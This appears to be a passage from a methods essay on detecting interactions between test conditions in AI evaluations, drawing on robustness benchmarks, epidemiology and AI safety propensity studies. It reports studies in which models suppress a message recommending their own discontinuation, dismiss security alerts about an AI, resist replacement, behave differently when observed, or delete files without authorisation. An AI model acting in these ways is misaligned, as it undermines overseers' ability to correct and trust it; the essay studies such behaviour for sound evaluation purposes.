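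*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) ran four vision-language models on 1,500 questions. It changed each image in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question's text in five ways (typing slips, hits on neighbouring keys, scanning errors such as "3" for "e", spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each type of change had four strengths, so every question had 20 image changes, 20 text changes and 400 combinations of the two. The models gave 2.6 million responses in total.

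The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes.

| Model | Questions that passed | Failed under at least one combination | Share of joint answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question had mild scanning errors, but answered "brown" when both problems were present.

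Because each Qwen question had 400 chances to fail, more than a quarter of the questions failed at least once, even though under 0.6% of their joint answers were wrong. The questions that failed did so about seven times on average.

Random errors alone do not explain these results, although they can affect many questions over 400 attempts. If failures had struck the Qwen questions at random, at a rate that affected the same number of questions, about 4–5% of the questions would have failed at least twice, but 20–22% did. When Wan and Wang reran every Qwen failure, about 90% failed again, compared with under 1% of matched combinations that had passed. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a single grading error would matter most, and upheld 57 of them.

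Steps 1 and 2 therefore hold for many particular questions. The number depends on the size of the test. With three kinds of image change and three of text change instead of five of each, the affected share of Qwen questions falls to about 15–16% on average. The study also has no comparison with 400 new single changes. A model might fail under some of those too on questions it only just gets right, so the results do not show that combinations expose more failures than the same number of new single changes would.

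Of the Qwen questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11–14% failed at least one weaker combination. Each strength is a separate edit, and a stronger typing change can alter different letters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of strength or show that stronger changes do less harm.

### Does each change contribute by itself?

M³-Test records only whether answers are right, so it cannot test step 3. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a similar design and also measures answer margins.

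Their tool makes image variants by converting a picture into a 32×32 grid of codes, each standing for a reusable visual pattern. It swaps the 15 most common codes for others and converts the grid back into a picture. It makes text variants by paraphrasing the question and substituting words. Filters then remove variants that are likely to change the correct answer.

Each joint failure has four matched cells: the original, the image change alone, the text change alone, and both changes together. The original is also converted to codes and back, so that distortion from the conversion is the same in every cell. A failure on both changes together counts as a joint failure only if the model gets the other three cells right and a separate AI judge confirms that all four have the same correct answer.

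That last check matters for step 2 because two changes can each preserve the correct answer but change it when combined. This happened in 8.3% of the 110,152 candidate joint failures, and in those cases the model's new answer may have been right. The checks together rejected 22.5% of the candidates and left 85,390. Human reviewers agreed with about 90–95% of a sample of these.

The main experiment tested two models on each of three tasks: matching captions to images, judging statements about pairs of images, and answering open questions. It used 100 originals per model and 1,000 joint tests per original. Between 9% and 20% of the joint tests produced a confirmed failure. In one failure, one change slightly shifted the shading of some doughnuts and the other reworded the question "What color are the donuts?" The model answered "brown" to the original and to each change alone, but "yellow"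 when the two changes were combined.

#### Predicting the joint margin

Duan and colleagues define the margin as the log-probability of the best acceptable answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave in the joint cell. They predict the joint margin by adding the effects of the two changes:

predicted joint margin = image-only margin + text-only margin − original margin

If the prediction is zero or negative, the separate effects are enough to account for the failure, and they call it additive. If the prediction is positive but the model still fails, they call it an interaction failure. These invented margins show one of each:

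| Original | Image change only | Text change only | Predicted for both | Observed for both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Additive |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Interaction |

The analysis left out 622 failures by one model, PaliGemma, because its scores did not match the answers it gave. Of the remaining 84,768, 83.5% were additive and 16.5% were interaction failures. The interaction share ranged from 13.8% for PaliGemma on open questions to 22.6% for ViLT on statements about image pairs.

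Every additive failure contradicts step 3. The model answered correctly under each change alone, so both single-change margins are positive. The prediction is zero or negative, so these two margins add up to no more than the original margin, and each must be smaller than it. Each change alone therefore moved the model towards the wrong answer. This was true of about 70,800 failures that looked like pure conjunctions when the tester counted only right and wrong answers.

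The same arithmetic limits how many of the interactions could be non-removable. If a change raised the margin by itself and the model still failed with both changes, its effect would reverse, and no change of scale could remove the interaction. The predicted margin would also be positive, so the failure would count as an interaction failure. Therefore, at most 16.5% of these joint failures can involve non-removable interactions in the margin. The paper does not report how many of the 16.5% involved such a reversal.

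#### Why joint margins were less negative than predicted

The interaction contrast is the observed joint margin minus the predicted one. Its median was +0.124, and it was positive for all six model-task pairs, so the joint margin was usually less negative than the prediction. In the additive example above, the prediction is −0.3 and the observed margin is −0.2, a contrast of +0.1.

Interaction failures always have a negative contrast, because the predicted margin is positive and the observed margin is not. The positive median therefore comes from the additive failures. Three quarters of all the failures had a contrast of at least +0.049, so at least about nine in ten additive failures had a joint margin above the prediction.

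In most of these failures, the two changes together reduced the margin by slightly less than the sum of their separate reductions. The model still failed because the combined reduction was enough to use up the original margin. A tester who saw only that the model passed with neither change and with each one alone, but failed with both, would wrongly conclude that the changes strongly reinforced each other.

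Case selection may have affected the size of the contrast. Choosing only joint failures favours negative contrasts, because a case is more likely to fail when its joint margin is below the prediction. Choosing originals that the model got right favours positive contrasts, because a high original margin lowers the prediction.

### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

VLTest also provides evidence against step 5. On the two tasks with yes-or-no answers, a tester with the margins from the other three cells would have predicted about 82% of the joint failures in advance. On open questions, the tester cannot make this prediction in advance, because they do not know which wrong answer to use in the margin until the model gives it.

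The analysis covers only combinations that failed, so it does not show how often an additive prediction would raise a false alarm. False alarms could be common, since joint margins tended to be higher than predicted. A tester could still use the predictions to decide which combinations to run first.

#### Averages that add almost exactly

The average results in M³-Test allow another check of step 5. They cover all 1,500 questions, including those that models failed in their original form. The single-change average weights image and text changes equally, so the additive prediction for the joint failure rate is twice that average minus the failure rate on the original questions.

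| Model | Originals | Single changes | Joint changes, predicted | Joint changes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 58.67% | 60.00% | 61.33% | 61.42% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.87% | 32.10% | 33.33% | 33.37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.53% | 30.62% | 32.71% | 32.72% |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.40% | 25.72% | 27.04% | 27.04% |

From 41 tests per question, a tester could have predicted the average result of the other 400 to within 0.1 percentage points for all four models. Yet more than a quarter of the Qwen questions that passed those 41 tests failed under at least one combination.

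Both results can be true because opposite patterns cancel in the average. Some combinations cause a failure that neither change causes alone, which raises the joint rate above the prediction. In other cases, either change alone causes a failure and the two together still produce only one, which lowers the joint rate below the prediction. The joint rate also falls when one change undoes a failure that the other causes. Simple tests can therefore predict how many failures will occur without identifying which questions the model will fail.

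Other models' results help find those questions. Wan and Wang ranked the 400 combinations by how often three other models had failed on them. Running the first 25 on new images exposed about 80% of the affected Qwen questions. Pairwise covering arrays, which guarantee only that every pair of settings appears in at least one test, found 53–57% with the same number of runs. The ranking requires earlier joint tests, so it does not directly refute step 5, but its success shows that different models share patterns of joint failure.

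#### TestifAI's predictions

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of complex combinations of distortions from the results of simpler ones. They tested four image models and one language model, using distortions such as blur, brightness and typing errors at five strengths. Three distortions, each absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 tests. TestifAI runs the 91 tests that use at most two distortions and predicts the results of the 125 that use all three.

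The paper treats distortions as independent when their success rates multiply. If a model is right 90% of the time under one distortion and 80% under another, independence predicts that it will be right 72% of the time when both are applied together. Adding a third distortion, under which the model is right 70% of the time, lowers the prediction to 50.4%.

The product rule is additivity in the log success rate, but without the correction for the baseline. The study's object detector for self-driving cars was right 82.2% of the time with no distortion. Two harmless distortions would each leave it at 82.2%, but the product rule would predict 67.6% for the two together, so a tester would wrongly conclude that they interact. Dividing the product by the baseline success rate corrects this.

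TestifAI's reported predictions come from a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, rather than from this rule. The forest was trained on the results with one and two distortions, and it predicted aggregate success with three and four distortions to within 7%. The method needed 60–80% fewer model runs than testing everything.

An aggregate here is the average success rate over a region of the test space. It can be accurate even when individual predictions are far off, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. If one of the 125 three-way combinations had a success rate 40 percentage points below its prediction, that error would shift the average over all 125 by only 0.3 points. Some regions also include tests used to train the forest. In the region containing only severe three-way combinations, the aggregate error reached 10.9 points.

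A random forest cannot predict a success rate lower than the lowest in its training data, because its predictions are averages of outcomes in that data. Success rates generally fell as the number of distortions rose, so the worst combinations are the hardest for it to predict.

Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may be wrong when a model has higher-order effects that single and pairwise tests do not reveal, and they suggest adding a few three-way tests. Suppose the effects of three distortions add up, but reach the threshold for failure only when all three are present. All 91 single and pairwise tests would show no drop in success, so the forest would predict no drop for the three together. But the margins in these tests would shrink with each added distortion, which could help predict the failure. If the margins did not move until all three distortions were present, neither method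 would predict it. Step 5 can therefore be true when tests record only passes and failures, but false when they also record margins.

### The defence of conjunctions

Step 4 is easier to defend because it can be restated as a claim about how many runs fail. Epidemiologists do this with sufficient causes. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee an outcome, all of them needed for the guarantee. An outcome can have several sufficient causes. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) says that two factors have a sufficient-cause interaction if every list of sufficient causes that fits the outcomes includes at least one cause containing both factors.

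VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, worked out how to detect such interactions from observed rates. Earlier tests had assumed that a factor never prevents the outcome, but theirs do not. For two conditions, the test is:

p11 − p10 − p01 > 0

It works because at most p10 of all runs would fail both with the two conditions together and with A alone, and at most p01 would fail both with the two together and with B alone. Since p11 of all runs fail with the two together, at least p11 − p10 − p01 fail with both conditions but would fail with neither one alone.

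For the file-deletion agent, this is 21.5 − 5 − 5 = 11.5% of runs, more than half of the failures with both conditions present. The agent has no interaction in log-odds, yet in at least 11.5% of runs, removing either the deadline or the log file would prevent the deletion. Some of these runs, up to 1% of all runs, might also fail with neither condition, so at least 10.5% of runs fail only when both are present.

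If neither condition ever prevents a failure, the minimum rises to 12.5%, which equals the interaction in percentage points, and the maximum is 16.5%. The exact figure depends on how many runs would fail with either condition alone, which the four rates do not determine.

Medical studies often report the same test using relative risks. *Testing for Mechanistic Interactions in Long-Term Follow-Up Studies* describes a test of whether the relative excess risk due to interaction is greater than 1. That measure is p11/p00 − p10/p00 − p01/p00 + 1, so it exceeds 1 exactly when p11 − p10 − p01 is positive.

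The earlier data on smoking and asbestos also pass the test. At least 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 = 2.88% of smokers exposed to asbestos, or 64% of those with cancer, would have avoided cancer if either exposure had been absent. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* that 71% of these cancers needed both exposures. To get a single figure, they had to assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and use data on a second outcome. With the assumption alone, the share could be anywhere from 66% to 79%.

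A negative result does not rule out conjunctions. Qwen2.5-VL failed 32.7% of joint tests and an average of 30.6% of single-change tests, so p11 − p10 − p01 is about −28.5 percentage points. Yet Wan and Wang observed over a thousand joint failures on questions that the model answered correctly under each change alone. The test rarely detects conjunctions when the separate failure rates are high.

### What "the same run" means when outputs are random

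Saying that a run would have passed without the log file means comparing the same run under different conditions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a tester can make this comparison by running one question in all four cells. If the model samples its output at random, the tester first has to decide which run in one cell corresponds to which run in another.

One option is to use the same random numbers in every cell. In a simple version, each run draws one number between 0 and 100, and the agent fails in every cell whose failure rate is above that number. The agent then fails with both conditions but with neither alone when the number is between 5 and 21.5, which happens in 16.5% of runs. If each cell gets its own draw instead, the share is 21.5% × 95% × 95% = 19.4%.

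The failure rates are the same in both cases, so the exact share depends on how the tester matches the runs, but it is at least 11.5% under any matching. With a real language model, sharing a random seed does not determine a single way to match the runs, because different sampling programs can turn the same random numbers into different tokens.

Fresh draws can also make a failure seem to need both conditions when neither has any effect. If a model fails 20% of the time in every cell, one run per cell will show a failure with both conditions and a pass with each alone in 12.8% of cases (20% × 80% × 80%). The test based on rates avoids this error because p11 − p10 − p01 is negative (−20%).

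Duan and colleagues guarded against chance results in two commercial models by repeating each cell five times and using the majority verdict. In the 20% example, this rule would reduce false conjunctions to about 1%, because the joint input would have to fail the first call and then at least three of the five repeats. But a majority verdict is also a threshold. If each change alone makes a model fail 40% of the time and the two together 60%, the most likely verdicts are a pass for each change alone and a fail for the two together.

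Another option is to treat the outcome of a particular run as a matter of chance, instead of asking what that run would have done. VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, give each individual a probability of the outcome under every combination of exposures. For an AI agent, the individual would be a particular prompt and set-up. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) explains that VanderWeele and Robins attach a random variable to each conjunction to determine whether that conjunction is sufficient on a given occasion. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that sufficient-cause interactions need new or extended definitions in this setting.

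The test on rates still has a clear meaning here if conditions outside a conjunction do not change its chance of taking effect. If no cause of deletion involved both the deadline and the log file, any cause that operates when both are present would operate just as often with only one of them, so p11 could not exceed p10 + p01. The agent's joint rate of 21.5% is more than 5% + 5%, so some cause must involve both. That cause might be ordinary, such as a deadline that makes the agent more likely to be misled by the log file.

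### Conjunctions in behaviour and in mechanism

The test on failure rates can establish a conjunction in behaviour, where a run fails when both conditions are present and passes if either is missing. It cannot establish a conjunction in mechanism, where something inside the model responds only when both conditions are present.

In some runs, the file-deletion agent could delete files only when both the deadline and the log file are present, even if the two conditions have separate effects inside the agent that add exactly. Under the threshold model behind log-odds, each condition adds 1.65 to a run's random tendency to delete files. If a run's random tendency is the same in all four cells, then in 16.5% of runs neither condition alone causes a deletion, but both together do.

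Epidemiologists call a sufficient-cause interaction a "mechanistic interaction", but they use the term more broadly. A threshold on a sum counts as a mechanistic interaction, because the deadline and the log file together are sufficient for failure and neither is sufficient alone.

Observed rates also don't determine which sufficient causes exist. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* points out that two factors provide only four rates, while the general model has nine classes of cause. Even knowing how one individual would respond under every combination of the factors is not always enough, because different sets of sufficient causes can produce the same responses, as *Unraveling Causality* explains.

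VanderWeele and Richardson give an example with three factors. In terms of an agent, suppose that it fails with B alone, C alone, A and B, A and C, or all three, and passes otherwise. Two lists of causes fit all eight cells:

- A with B, B without C, or C without B
- A with C, B without C, or C without B

A works together with B in one list and with C in the other. No pass-or-fail test of these three conditions can distinguish the two lists.

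Changing the strength of a condition can help show why a failure seems to need several conditions. The earlier agent with a limit of 100,000 tokens loses its instructions only when its input includes both the log file and the chat history. But if the log file were 90,000 tokens long instead of 50,000, it and the 20,000-token task would exceed the limit without the chat history. At the sizes tested, the failure needs both conditions, but its underlying cause is the total length of the input.

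Suppose instead that the deadline makes the agent choose deletion, and the chat history hides the rule about asking first. A tighter deadline would not cause an unauthorised deletion while the rule remained visible, and a longer chat history would not cause one if the agent had no reason to delete anything. If strengthening each condition alone never produces a failure, even far beyond the levels in the original test, it becomes more plausible that the mechanism requires both conditions. The tester also has to check the margins, because an effect that levels off before reaching the threshold would give the same result.

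## Which scale to use

A tester who reports an interaction has to justify the scale they used. Some researchers want the scale that measures the amount of harm. Others want one that makes small and large failure rates comparable, or one that follows from a known mechanism. A stricter approach is to accept only conclusions that hold on every scale that increases with the failure rate, and a more practical one is to use whichever scale best predicts failure rates for untested combinations.

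### Failure rates, to count harm

Epidemiologists often recommend measuring interactions as differences in risk, because a health service with limited money wants to prevent as many cases as possible. VanderWeele and Knol make this case in their tutorial. The same reasoning applies to the file-deletion agent. If its developer can remove the deadline from only 1,000 runs, choosing runs with the long log file would cut the deletion rate from 21.5% to 5% and prevent 165 deletions. Choosing runs without the file would cut the rate from 5% to 1% and prevent 40.

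Other scales are worse for this decision. Removing the deadline divides the failure rate by 4.3 with the log file and by 5 without it, so a developer using risk ratios would wrongly prioritize the runs without the log file. The odds ratio is 5.2 in both cases, so it doesn't help the developer choose between them.

The main objection to using differences in rates is that a difference may hold only at the baseline where the tester measured it. Safety testers often adjust their tests until failures are common enough to study. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, and tried around a dozen changes to some of them. A 16.5-point effect from such a test cannot carry over to ordinary use if the failure rate there is too low to fall by 16.5 points. An odds ratio can carry over in principle. For example, a deadline that multiplies the odds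 of failure by 5.2 everywhere would raise a failure rate of 0.01% to about 0.05%. But a constant odds ratio is also an assumption, and testers cannot check it at only one baseline.

### Log-odds, to compare unequal baselines

Järviniemi and colleagues chose log-odds for the UK AI Security Institute's propensity study. They built 11 environments in which an AI model could take unsanctioned actions, which are actions of its own that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter could dismiss a security alert about an AI. A separate AI judge classified each run.

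The researchers varied 12 conditions. They called six of them strategic, because these affect whether misbehaviour would serve an AI's goals:

- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether the AI faces a threat such as replacement
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaviour would achieve its aim
- whether its reasoning is private

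Three of the other six conditions were instructions about misbehaviour, independence and reasoning. The remaining three were the amount of irrelevant content, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. The researchers did 628,653 runs across 23 language models, and for each run they set every condition at random, independently of the others.

They chose odds ratios partly to make effects on rates near zero comparable with effects on higher rates. They also wanted to study changes in behaviour, because absolute rates are weak evidence about causes when researchers have tuned the environment. A model might resist shutdown because it has a general tendency to preserve itself, or because a carefully built prompt can push it into almost any behaviour. Comparing its behaviour with and without a threat helps to distinguish these explanations.

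Odds ratios are harder to interpret than rates, however. The paper describes a 2:1 odds ratio as loosely a doubling of the rate. That is accurate when failures are rare, but at a baseline failure rate of 50%, doubling the odds raises the rate only to 67%.

#### The additive model

The study's main statistical model has no interaction terms:

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c1(F1) + c2(F2) + … + c12(F12)

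F1 to F12 are the settings of the conditions, and each function c gives every setting its own effect. Each pair of AI model and environment has its own baseline b. When the researchers pooled several models or environments, they used the same effects for all of them.

The statistical model is Bayesian, and the prior for each effect is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The prior matters because 74 of the 253 pairs of AI model and environment produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the data from those pairs contain almost no information about the effects in log-odds. The researchers left six of the 23 AI models out of one comparison because those models' results largely reflected the priors.

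Goal instructions, goal conflicts, explicit discouragement of misbehaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Strategic conditions accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 conditions explained, and for 30% to 70% of it in most AI models. This share did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

#### The one interaction test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test for interactions, checking whether the effectiveness of misbehaviour mattered more when the AI had a stated goal, when nobody would review its actions, or when it had particular reasoning instructions. An AI that acts for the sake of consequences might well show such a pattern. They found nothing significant and tested no further interactions because estimates of interactions are more uncertain, many interactions would average out across models and environments, and interactions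 are probably smaller than main effects.

The sampling plan added to the considerable uncertainty about this interaction. The AI had a stated goal in 89% of runs and misbehaviour would have worked in 85%, so only about one run in 60 met neither condition. If failure rates are similar across the four combinations of these conditions, the interaction's standard error is about 3.2 times that of the main effect of whether misbehaviour works. The study found that even this main effect was small.

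Interactions can average out, so a pooled test might find nothing even when they are present. The third reason depends on the scale. In the earlier example, the three conditions add in log-odds, so they have no interaction on that scale. Measured in percentage points, each condition alone raises the failure rate by about 0.25 points, while the three-way interaction is 53 points.

The study's other results suggest that some effects do vary between environments. In one environment, where a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, the Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to comply unless there was a goal conflict. When the researchers removed this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the AI models. They describe a better statistical model that would let each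 effect vary between environments, but it would need many more environments than they had.

#### The unexplained half

For a few selected pairs of AI model and environment, the researchers also estimated how well an additive model could predict behaviour. They ran a random subset of configurations 29 more times each, for 30 runs in total. They used the estimated failure rate of each configuration to estimate how much of the variation was predictable from the settings and how much was randomness in the AI model's output. A fuller additive model, which included conditions specific to each environment and a separate effect for each of eight goals, explained on average about half of the predictable variation.

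Interactions cannot account for all of the other half. In one environment, the AI reviewed transcripts for cheating, and a random seed determined which transcripts it saw. This selection strongly affected gpt-oss-120b, but neither version of the additive model included it. Estimation error also contributes. The explained share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out above 100%, which is impossible. With 30 runs, a configuration that fails 3% of the time has a 40% chance of showing no failures, which makes it look perfectly predictable. If the effects add on another scale, such as probit, an additive model in log-odds will also miss some variation that a model on that scale would capture. Interactions in log-odds could still be substantial, but the explained share does not measure them.

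### A scale from a known mechanism

A tester who knows how an underlying quantity turns into a failure can choose the scale from that mechanism. The log success rate suits an answer that needs every token to be right, and the complementary log-log suits a prompt that fails if any of several attempts fails. The rule is also known exactly for a vote.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups of five AI agents that share a fishery and vote on laws written as code. Some laws exile a member. In a controlled test, agents voted on either exiling a named member immediately or exiling an unnamed member in a later round. They saw either a one-sentence summary of the law or its full source code. Each approval rate below comes from about 240 ballots.

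| Voters saw | Victim named | Exile deferred | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 12.3% | 74.3% | 62 points | 6.0 | 20.6 |
| Source code | 4.2% | 35.4% | 31 points | 8.4 | 12.5 |

Rehm reports that the source code widened the gap from sixfold to eightfold, but it halved the gap in percentage points. The odds ratio also fell, but if the ballots are independent, chance could explain the change in either ratio.

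For the agent facing exile, the important outcome is whether the law passes. If five agents who saw the summary voted independently at these rates, a majority would approve the law 1.5% of the time with a named victim and 89% of the time with a deferred exile. If they saw the source code instead, these figures would be 0.07% and 24%. The gap would therefore fall from 87 points to 24. This result follows from the voting rule and doesn't require choosing between points and odds.

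A known mechanism usually covers only the last step. The majority rule converts votes into laws but does not determine how a deadline or a named victim changes a language model's vote. Real votes are also not independent, because agents share a discussion and some of them face exile. If an agent can fail in two different ways, each with its own link, a single simple link may not fit the combined failure rate.

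### Only what holds on every increasing scale

Loftus's answer was to draw only conclusions that hold under every increasing change of scale. Rehm's data support one such conclusion. In a separate set of ballots on an exile law, a note telling voters to act in their own interest raised approval of exiling another agent by 13 percentage points and lowered approval of the voter's own exile by 14. No increasing change of scale can give both effects the same sign. Five of the eight models showed the reversal individually, so averaging over models did not create it, although each of their rates came from only 30 ballots.

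This standard doesn't require a link function, but a tester who follows it strictly can neither support nor reject an underlying interaction when the observed one is removable. Removable interactions are common in claims that a failure occurs only when several conditions are met.

A reversal can also be misleading if the study's design is flawed. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked questions in English or Norwegian and requested answers in either language. They measured the length of the answers, not failures.

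| Average length in words | English answer | Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues found the interaction on both the raw scale (z = 25.6) and a log scale (z = 23.0). Checking both scales is good practice, though the averages already suggested it would appear on both, because English answers were longer than Norwegian ones after an English prompt and shorter after a Norwegian prompt.

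But the prompts in the two mixed-language cells also included an explicit instruction, such as "answer in Norwegian", which the other two cells lacked. If this instruction shortens an answer by 150 words, a Norwegian prompt by 9 and answering in Norwegian by 74, these three effects reproduce all four averages without any interaction between the languages. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction's effect is mixed in with the others. Only a new experiment with the same kind of instruction in every cell could separate them.

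### What other factorial studies chose

Many researchers choose a scale by choosing a standard statistical method. In an early example, *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested language models in 1,536 set-ups that varied features such as the wording of the instructions and the number of worked examples. They used analysis of variance on accuracy, which tests whether effects add in percentage points, and counted each feature's significant two-way and three-way interactions. They advised that the main effects of features with few interactions could be interpreted directly.

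Accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%. The logistic curve is fairly straight over much of that range, so switching to log-odds might have changed little. A bigger problem is that the questions had three possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about a third right. A helpful feature may then show no benefit until something else lifts the model above chance, and some interactions may be due to this floor on accuracy. The number of significant interactions also depends on sample size, so a feature with none may still have interactions that the test was too small to detect.

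The choice of method has more effect when failure rates are close to zero. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that negotiated with and without a user to consult. Without a user, 2.6% of agents misbehaved towards the other side, compared with 5.5% with one. The paper used a linear probability model, which assumes that effects add in percentage points, to check whether longer negotiations explained the difference. Controlling for length reduced the gap from 2.9 to 2.0 points, so length explained about a third of it.

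In the same study, misbehaviour also rose more steeply with length when a user was present. This is an interaction in percentage points, but it may not be one in log-odds. The logistic curve is about twice as steep at 5.5%, the rate with a user, as at 2.6%, the rate without one. Length could therefore have the same effect on the log-odds in both groups and still produce a percentage-point slope about twice as steep with a user. Misbehaviour was more common with a user on either scale.

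Logistic regression handles the floor better, but only for the interactions that the analyst includes. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulative prompts make models less accurate and more willing to accept a user's wrong answer. They crossed two system prompts, one favouring truth and one favouring the user's approval, with four manipulative styles:

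- demands for obedience
- insults
- approval that depends on compliance
- pressure to ignore contrary evidence

The design used by An and colleagues has 32 cells. Their logistic model includes interactions between the system prompt and each style but none between styles, so it assumes that the effects of insults and demands for obedience add in log-odds, even though the design includes every cell needed to check this. They code each condition as −1 or +1, which makes each interaction coefficient a quarter of the difference of differences in log-odds. The logistic model also has no separate baseline for each question, so averaging over easy and hard questions could create or hide an interaction.

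Rehm used logistic regression but reported effects in percentage points. The fitted model predicts each ballot's chance of approval with and without a given note, and the note's effect is the average difference across ballots. Because the design is balanced, these estimates exactly match the raw differences between average approval rates. The main effects therefore do not depend on the assumption that effects add in log-odds.

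A single average can still obscure an interaction. When the fishery could not feed everyone, a note about duty to the community raised approval of the voter's own exile from 34% to 91%. When fish were abundant, the note changed approval by at most 9 points from a baseline of 4%. The note's effect also differs on the log-odds scale, because it multiplied the odds of approval by about 20 when fish were scarce and by at most 3.6 when they were abundant.

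### The scale that predicts best

Testers can compare scales by how well each one predicts the failure rates of combinations left out of the analysis. This is useful when they can run only some of the combinations and want to know how often the others will fail. TestifAI uses this kind of prediction to reduce testing, and geneticists use it to judge the curves they fit to their measurements.

A flexible curve can predict well without being the true link, because it can absorb a real interaction, as in the dispute over protein data. Similar links can also fit the tested cells about equally well but give different predictions beyond them, as log-odds and probit do for the file-deletion agent.

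The tester must also choose a scale for measuring prediction error. Suppose one model predicts a failure rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 1%, and another predicts 50% when the true rate is 60%. Squared error in percentage points makes the second mistake more than 100 times as bad as the first. The log score, which is based on the probability a model gave to the observed outcomes, makes it only about 1.4 times as bad. A tester worried about rare failures should prefer the log score.

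### A procedure for testers

These positions partly apply to different questions, so a tester can use several of them in one analysis. Failure rates are the natural choice for deciding which fix prevents the most harm, and log-odds for comparing models with very different baseline failure rates. Neither scale alone is enough to support a claim that conditions interact.

The tester should first publish the number of runs and failures in every cell, including cells with no failures, so that readers can calculate the interaction on any scale. Publishing every cell is easy for a 2×2 test but impossible for the propensity study. An environment that varies all 12 of the study's conditions has about 7.4 million combinations, more than ten times the total number of runs. In such cases the tester can publish the individual runs, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their transcripts, and readers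 can then build a table for any pair of conditions.

Next, the tester looks for sign reversals with good evidence in both directions. Twelve conditions form 66 pairs, so searching them all will turn up some reversals by chance unless the tester corrects for the number of comparisons.

The tester can then fit additive models under several links and check whether any cells depart from the predictions. The November 2026 audit method by Rahul and colleagues shows how to do this for many subgroups at once:

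1. Fit a regression that gives each attribute a separate effect and includes no interactions.
2. Measure how far each subgroup's average answers lie from the prediction.
3. Create 2,000 artificial datasets by keeping each persona's predicted answers and randomly flipping the sign of its deviations from them. This preserves the separate effects and cancels the interactions.
4. Flag a subgroup only if its standardised distance exceeds the largest distance in 95% of the artificial datasets.

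The method should falsely flag an interaction in no more than 5% of datasets that have none. In tests on continuous answers, it did so in 8.7% of datasets when the researchers combined the answers into scale scores, and in 4.7% when they used individual items. The false-flag rate rose to 20% after they rounded the answers to the four or five points of a questionnaire. The published alternatives they tested on rounded answers raised false flags in at least 73% of datasets.

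Many of the extra flags after rounding mark real interactions on the rounded scale, not random errors. The answers had no interaction before rounding, but in an average dataset, rounding moved about three of the 738 subgroups far enough from the additive prediction for the method to detect. Rahul and colleagues therefore recommend confirming individual flags with an ordinal model.

Their method of generating artificial data does not suit rare failures because it assumes that positive and negative deviations are equally likely. If an agent fails 1% of the time, most runs lie slightly below the prediction and a few lie far above it. A tester with pass-or-fail results can instead simulate new runs from the fitted additive model and apply the same rule for the largest departure. If a cell fails more often than predicted under every plausible link, the choice of link is unlikely to be the reason.

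The last step is to predict cells that were not used to fit the models. The table uses the earlier example of the agent with a deadline, a long log file and a nearly full disk. It shows what each model, fitted to the other seven cells, predicts when all three conditions are present.

| Model | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Failure rates, separate effects only | 18% |
| Failure rates, separate effects and pairs | 35% |
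| Probit, separate effects only | 67% |
| Log-odds, separate effects only | 88% |
| Complementary log-log, separate effects only | 99.9% |

The true rate is 88%. The model of rates with pairwise terms has seven coefficients, one for each cell in the fit, yet its prediction is still off by 53 percentage points. The log-odds model has only four coefficients and predicts the rate exactly, because the example's effects add in log-odds. Sampling error would make a real test less clear. With 1,000 runs per cell, the approximate 95% range for the prediction would be 78% to 94% for the log-odds model and 57% to 76% for the probit model, so the tester could still tell the two apart.

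A model can also predict one cell correctly by luck, so the tester should repeat the exercise with other cells left out. If the additive models under all plausible links underestimate the failure rate of the same combination each time, and more runs confirm the observed rate, the tester has good evidence for an interaction specific to that combination.
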